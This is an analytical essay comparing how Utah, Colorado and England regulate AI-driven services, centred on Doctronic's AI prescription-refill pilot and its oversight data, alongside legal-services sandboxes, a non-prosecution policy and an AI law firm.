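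The same memorandum contains much of the board's strongest argument. The office conceded that a patient's full history matters most for long-term conditions. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not that their kidneys have begun to fail or that another doctor has diagnosed bipolar disorder. A pharmacist or an emergency doctor can at least see the patient, whereas Doctronic's AI depends heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to type.

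The patient's usual doctor may not find out about the refill. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it does add the refill to the national prescription database.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical records or arrange a free video visit before renewing a prescription. It decided to make the company offer both and record why a patient declined. Its main reason was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. The case for making records optional was weaker than the office suggested, because in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent test results before renewing several drugs on the list. It also cited metformin, another listed drug, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant.

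### What the pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the company's figures for the first five months. The last column of this table applies the rates to 1,000 hypothetical requests, assuming the 97 percent figure is a share of the renewals the AI recommended.

| What happened | Reported rate | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
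| First doctor agreed | 91% of those | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those | 698 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 28% | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with its caution | 69% of those | 193 |
| Doctor thought it too cautious | 31% of those | 87 |

The method behind the 97 percent figure favoured the AI. A second doctor reviewed a case only if the first wanted more information, and the AI got credit if either approved. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

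The American College of Physicians (2026) raised a similar objection in June, telling the board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wanted independent evidence on missed problems and medication errors before any renewals were issued without a doctor's approval. The doctors' disagreements with the AI do not prove that it was dangerous either, because doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

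About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to analyse the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated them "minor-to-moderate" risk at most, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. It had no robust evidence of benefits because it had postponed most measurements of them.

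Oskowitz has said the company can respond to the overcautious decisions by tuning the system to approve more renewals. This would help the 87 patients in the table whose renewals the AI delayed unnecessarily, but it could also increase unsafe approvals. The state should treat a retuned system as a new one and restart the review, at least for the drugs affected.

### Whether the board was protecting patients or doctors

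Sixteen days after the letter, the office proposed changes based partly on concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also proposed limits on steroid renewals and a blood test for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

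Board members found the problem with flecainide, which the state's own process had missed. The company, the licensing division and several outside clinicians had all reviewed the list before launch. The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

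The signs of protectionism are mixed. The signatories prescribe for a living, cited no injury, and described refills as work "reserved" for licensed practitioners. They did not ask for limits on doctors who approve refills from a queue without looking at recent tests, and whose patients face a similar risk. But routine refills are not very lucrative, and the signatories expressed no concern about price or lost business, mentioning money only to warn about other people's financial motives.

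Public Citizen (2026) also supported suspension. Robert Steinbrook, one of the three people who signed its letter, co-wrote the group's ranking of medical boards by how rarely they discipline doctors, which makes him an unlikely ally for a board that is only protecting its profession. Public Citizen worried that doctors under pressure would approve whatever the AI recommended, and that patients would not be able to get the records they needed to prove a mistake.

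The board later set up a working group on AI that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals. It would have had little reason to help design safer pilots if it were intent on keeping AI out. Its objection seems mainly meant to protect the public, with some professional pride about who gets to make the decision.

### The pilots in late 2026

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the announcement, and the office has since made that phase harder to complete. Originally the company could advance after 250 renewals in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. If the groups match the nine or more classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Separate counts keep a problem that affects only blood thinners from being hidden among hundreds of safe renewals for allergies and heartburn. The office has also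 removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that the programme had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. Nolla's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. Two independent Utah doctors must approve each prescription at first, and agreement must reach 95 percent before the state relaxes that check. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement with the first reviewer would not have met this standard.

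Doctronic's initial term ran from October 2025 to October 2026. In late November the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still listed those dates on its website and noted that any continuation would need a decision. The office says that patients keep all their legal remedies and that companies must insure themselves against malpractice or cover the cost. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out how to divide the blame, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

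The FDA could also intervene, since Utah cannot waive federal law. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

### Complaints in Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020. Approved companies may have owners who are not lawyers, or provide legal help through trained nonlawyers or software. Companies report the number of services they have provided and the complaints they have received to the Office of Legal Services Innovation, which began under the court and later moved to the state bar. Customers can also complain to the office directly.

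The office looks for three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary or unsuitable service. Its activity reports have recorded roughly one complaint about harm for every several thousand services. Because the rate is per service, a customer who buys three documents counts three times. Even so, these figures are better than the records of most offices that police unlicensed legal work, which give no total to compare complaints against.

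Here too, complaints may capture only a small part of the harm. If one in 100 harmed customers complains, one complaint for every 5,000 services would mean that one service in 50 had done harm. Nobody knows the true share who complain, and it may be higher in a programme that tells customers where to write. To find out how often the services do harm, the office would need lawyers to check a random sample of the work, as doctors check Doctronic's renewals.

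The figures also provide little evidence about chatbots, because lawyers did or supervised much of the work. They are better evidence against the assumption that legal services become dangerous whenever someone other than a lawyer owns the company or does part of the job.

### Colorado's non-prosecution policy

A sandbox takes staff to run, and each company has to apply. In September 2025, Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel chose a cheaper method, becoming the first American regulator to adopt a general non-prosecution policy for unlicensed legal practice. A company can read the policy's conditions and decide whether to launch, without negotiating a contract.

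*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach to other states. The toolkit, from the Duke Center on Law & Tech and IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, draws on discussions with more than 250 people. It says the rules against unlicensed practice protect consumers, but also shield lawyers from competition and deter companies that cannot tell what is legal. A non-prosecution policy is meant to reduce the last two effects while still protecting consumers.

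More than three-quarters of civil cases in state courts involve someone without a lawyer. American lawyers give an average of about 30 hours of free help a year, and Bednarz and colleagues estimate that they would have to give more than 900 to offer some assistance to every household with a legal problem. Changing the rules can take years, and the technology will have changed by then. A regulator can adopt or revise a statement of its own intentions much faster.

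That flexibility is also the policy's weakness. The policy doesn't change the law, so a company cannot use it as a defence in a civil suit. It doesn't bind other enforcement bodies or the regulator's successors, and the office can withdraw it without going to the legislature, so it can't give an investor ten years of certainty. If every state wrote its own version, a national company might face 50 sets of conditions instead of 50 vague prohibitions. Bednarz and colleagues call such policies "a bridge, not a destination" and admit most of these limits.

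The paper is less convincing on which tools deserve protection. It contrasts general-purpose chatbots, which can give confident but wrong answers, with specialised legal tools, which commonly have a narrow scope, disclaimers, some oversight by lawyers and a way to refer users to a person. Those features are sensible, but they don't show whether a tool's answers are right. Requiring providers to publish test results as a condition of protection would be more useful. The Duke centre runs a programme for legal technology start-ups, so it is not a neutral observer of the industry, though the group included many lawyers who began as sceptics.

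The policy's effect will be hard to measure. Colorado's office received a record number of complaints in 2025, but it could not tell from complaints how many companies launched a tool because of the policy, or how many users the tools helped. Without regular reports from the companies, the office would know much less about a legal chatbot than Utah knows about Doctronic.

*Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a paper from the National Center for State Courts, proposes more durable changes. States could explicitly permit AI tools that have passed a review, or set up sandboxes. They could also narrow the ban to people who present themselves as lawyers without a licence. Under this last option, regulators could still pursue false-credential cases, which they already find easiest, but they would have no special power over a chatbot that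 openly identifies itself as software and gives terrible advice, so consumer protection law would have to cover those cases.

### England's authorisation of an AI law firm

England restricts much less legal work than American states do. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation or do a few other kinds of work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises firms as well as individual solicitors, so it could license an AI service by authorising the firm that provides it.

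In May 2025 the SRA announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A polite reminder letter to a debtor costs as little as £2. The system can guide a customer from that first letter to the trial, but it needs the customer's approval for each step. It may not propose case law, because the SRA considered the risk of invented citations too high. Named solicitors remain responsible for the firm's work, and the firm must carry insurance.

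Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, said he would check all of its output at first and later check only samples. This resembles Doctronic's phases, but Young risks more than Doctronic's named prescribers because the SRA has not promised to refrain from acting against his licence. The SRA can also fine the firm, restrict what it does or shut it down, and dissatisfied individuals and small businesses can complain to the Legal Ombudsman, who can order compensation.

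The SRA said it would monitor the new model closely, but it did not commit to publishing error rates or complaint figures for Garfield. Outsiders therefore have less information for judging Garfield than for judging Doctronic. Even if Garfield succeeds, that would not prove much about riskier services, because small debts are a narrow field with standard documents, and a mistake usually costs money that a court or an insurer can restore.

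Tarnwell's maker cannot get a licence in Illinois because none exists for a therapy chatbot. If the state licensed the business, the company could apply, accept conditions, pay for its own supervision and lose the licence if it broke the conditions. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licences for AI medical services. Utah's office has also suggested to the medical board that AI might one day qualify much as doctors do, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school and a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

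### How the four arrangements compare

| | Utah's Doctronic pilot | Utah's legal sandbox | Colorado's policy | Garfield in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information received | Monthly reports, sample cases and doctors' reviews | Service counts and complaints from companies and customers | Mainly complaints | Checks before approval, then ordinary supervision |
| Power to stop the service | Office can end the agreement at any time | Court can withdraw permission | Must bring a case, unless the company gives in | Regulator can restrict or close the firm |
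| Independence from incumbents | High, since the medical board only advises | Limited, since the state bar houses the office | Moderate, since lawyers' fees fund an office that answers to the court | Fairly high, since the SRA operates separately from the solicitors' association |
| Independence from vendors | Uncertain | Uncertain, since companies supply much of the data | Fairly high, since it has no contract with them | Fairly high, though firms' fees help fund it |

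Doctronic's pilot gives regulators the most information and the fastest way to stop a service, but it depends on officials who have reasons to want it to succeed. Fostering innovation is one of the AI office's three official aims. The state says it does not promote any company, and the agreement disclaims any endorsement, but the January press release called the partnership "groundbreaking". None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

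Outside advisers make up for some of this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists experienced clinicians who review proposals, including several from Intermountain and the University of Utah. Those institutions' health systems have now joined the programme, so their employees should not judge their own employer's pilots. An earlier list included a venture capital partner, but it also included Mello, who has publicly raised doubts about liability, so the state has not picked only enthusiasts.

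The office has commissioned an independent check of Doctronic's figures and says that outside evaluators will vet future proposals. An independent doctor with access to patients' full medical records could look for errors that neither the AI nor the company's reviewers could have seen. The medical board could help choose that doctor and the cases to examine, while leaving the final decision to officials whose practices do not compete with the AI.
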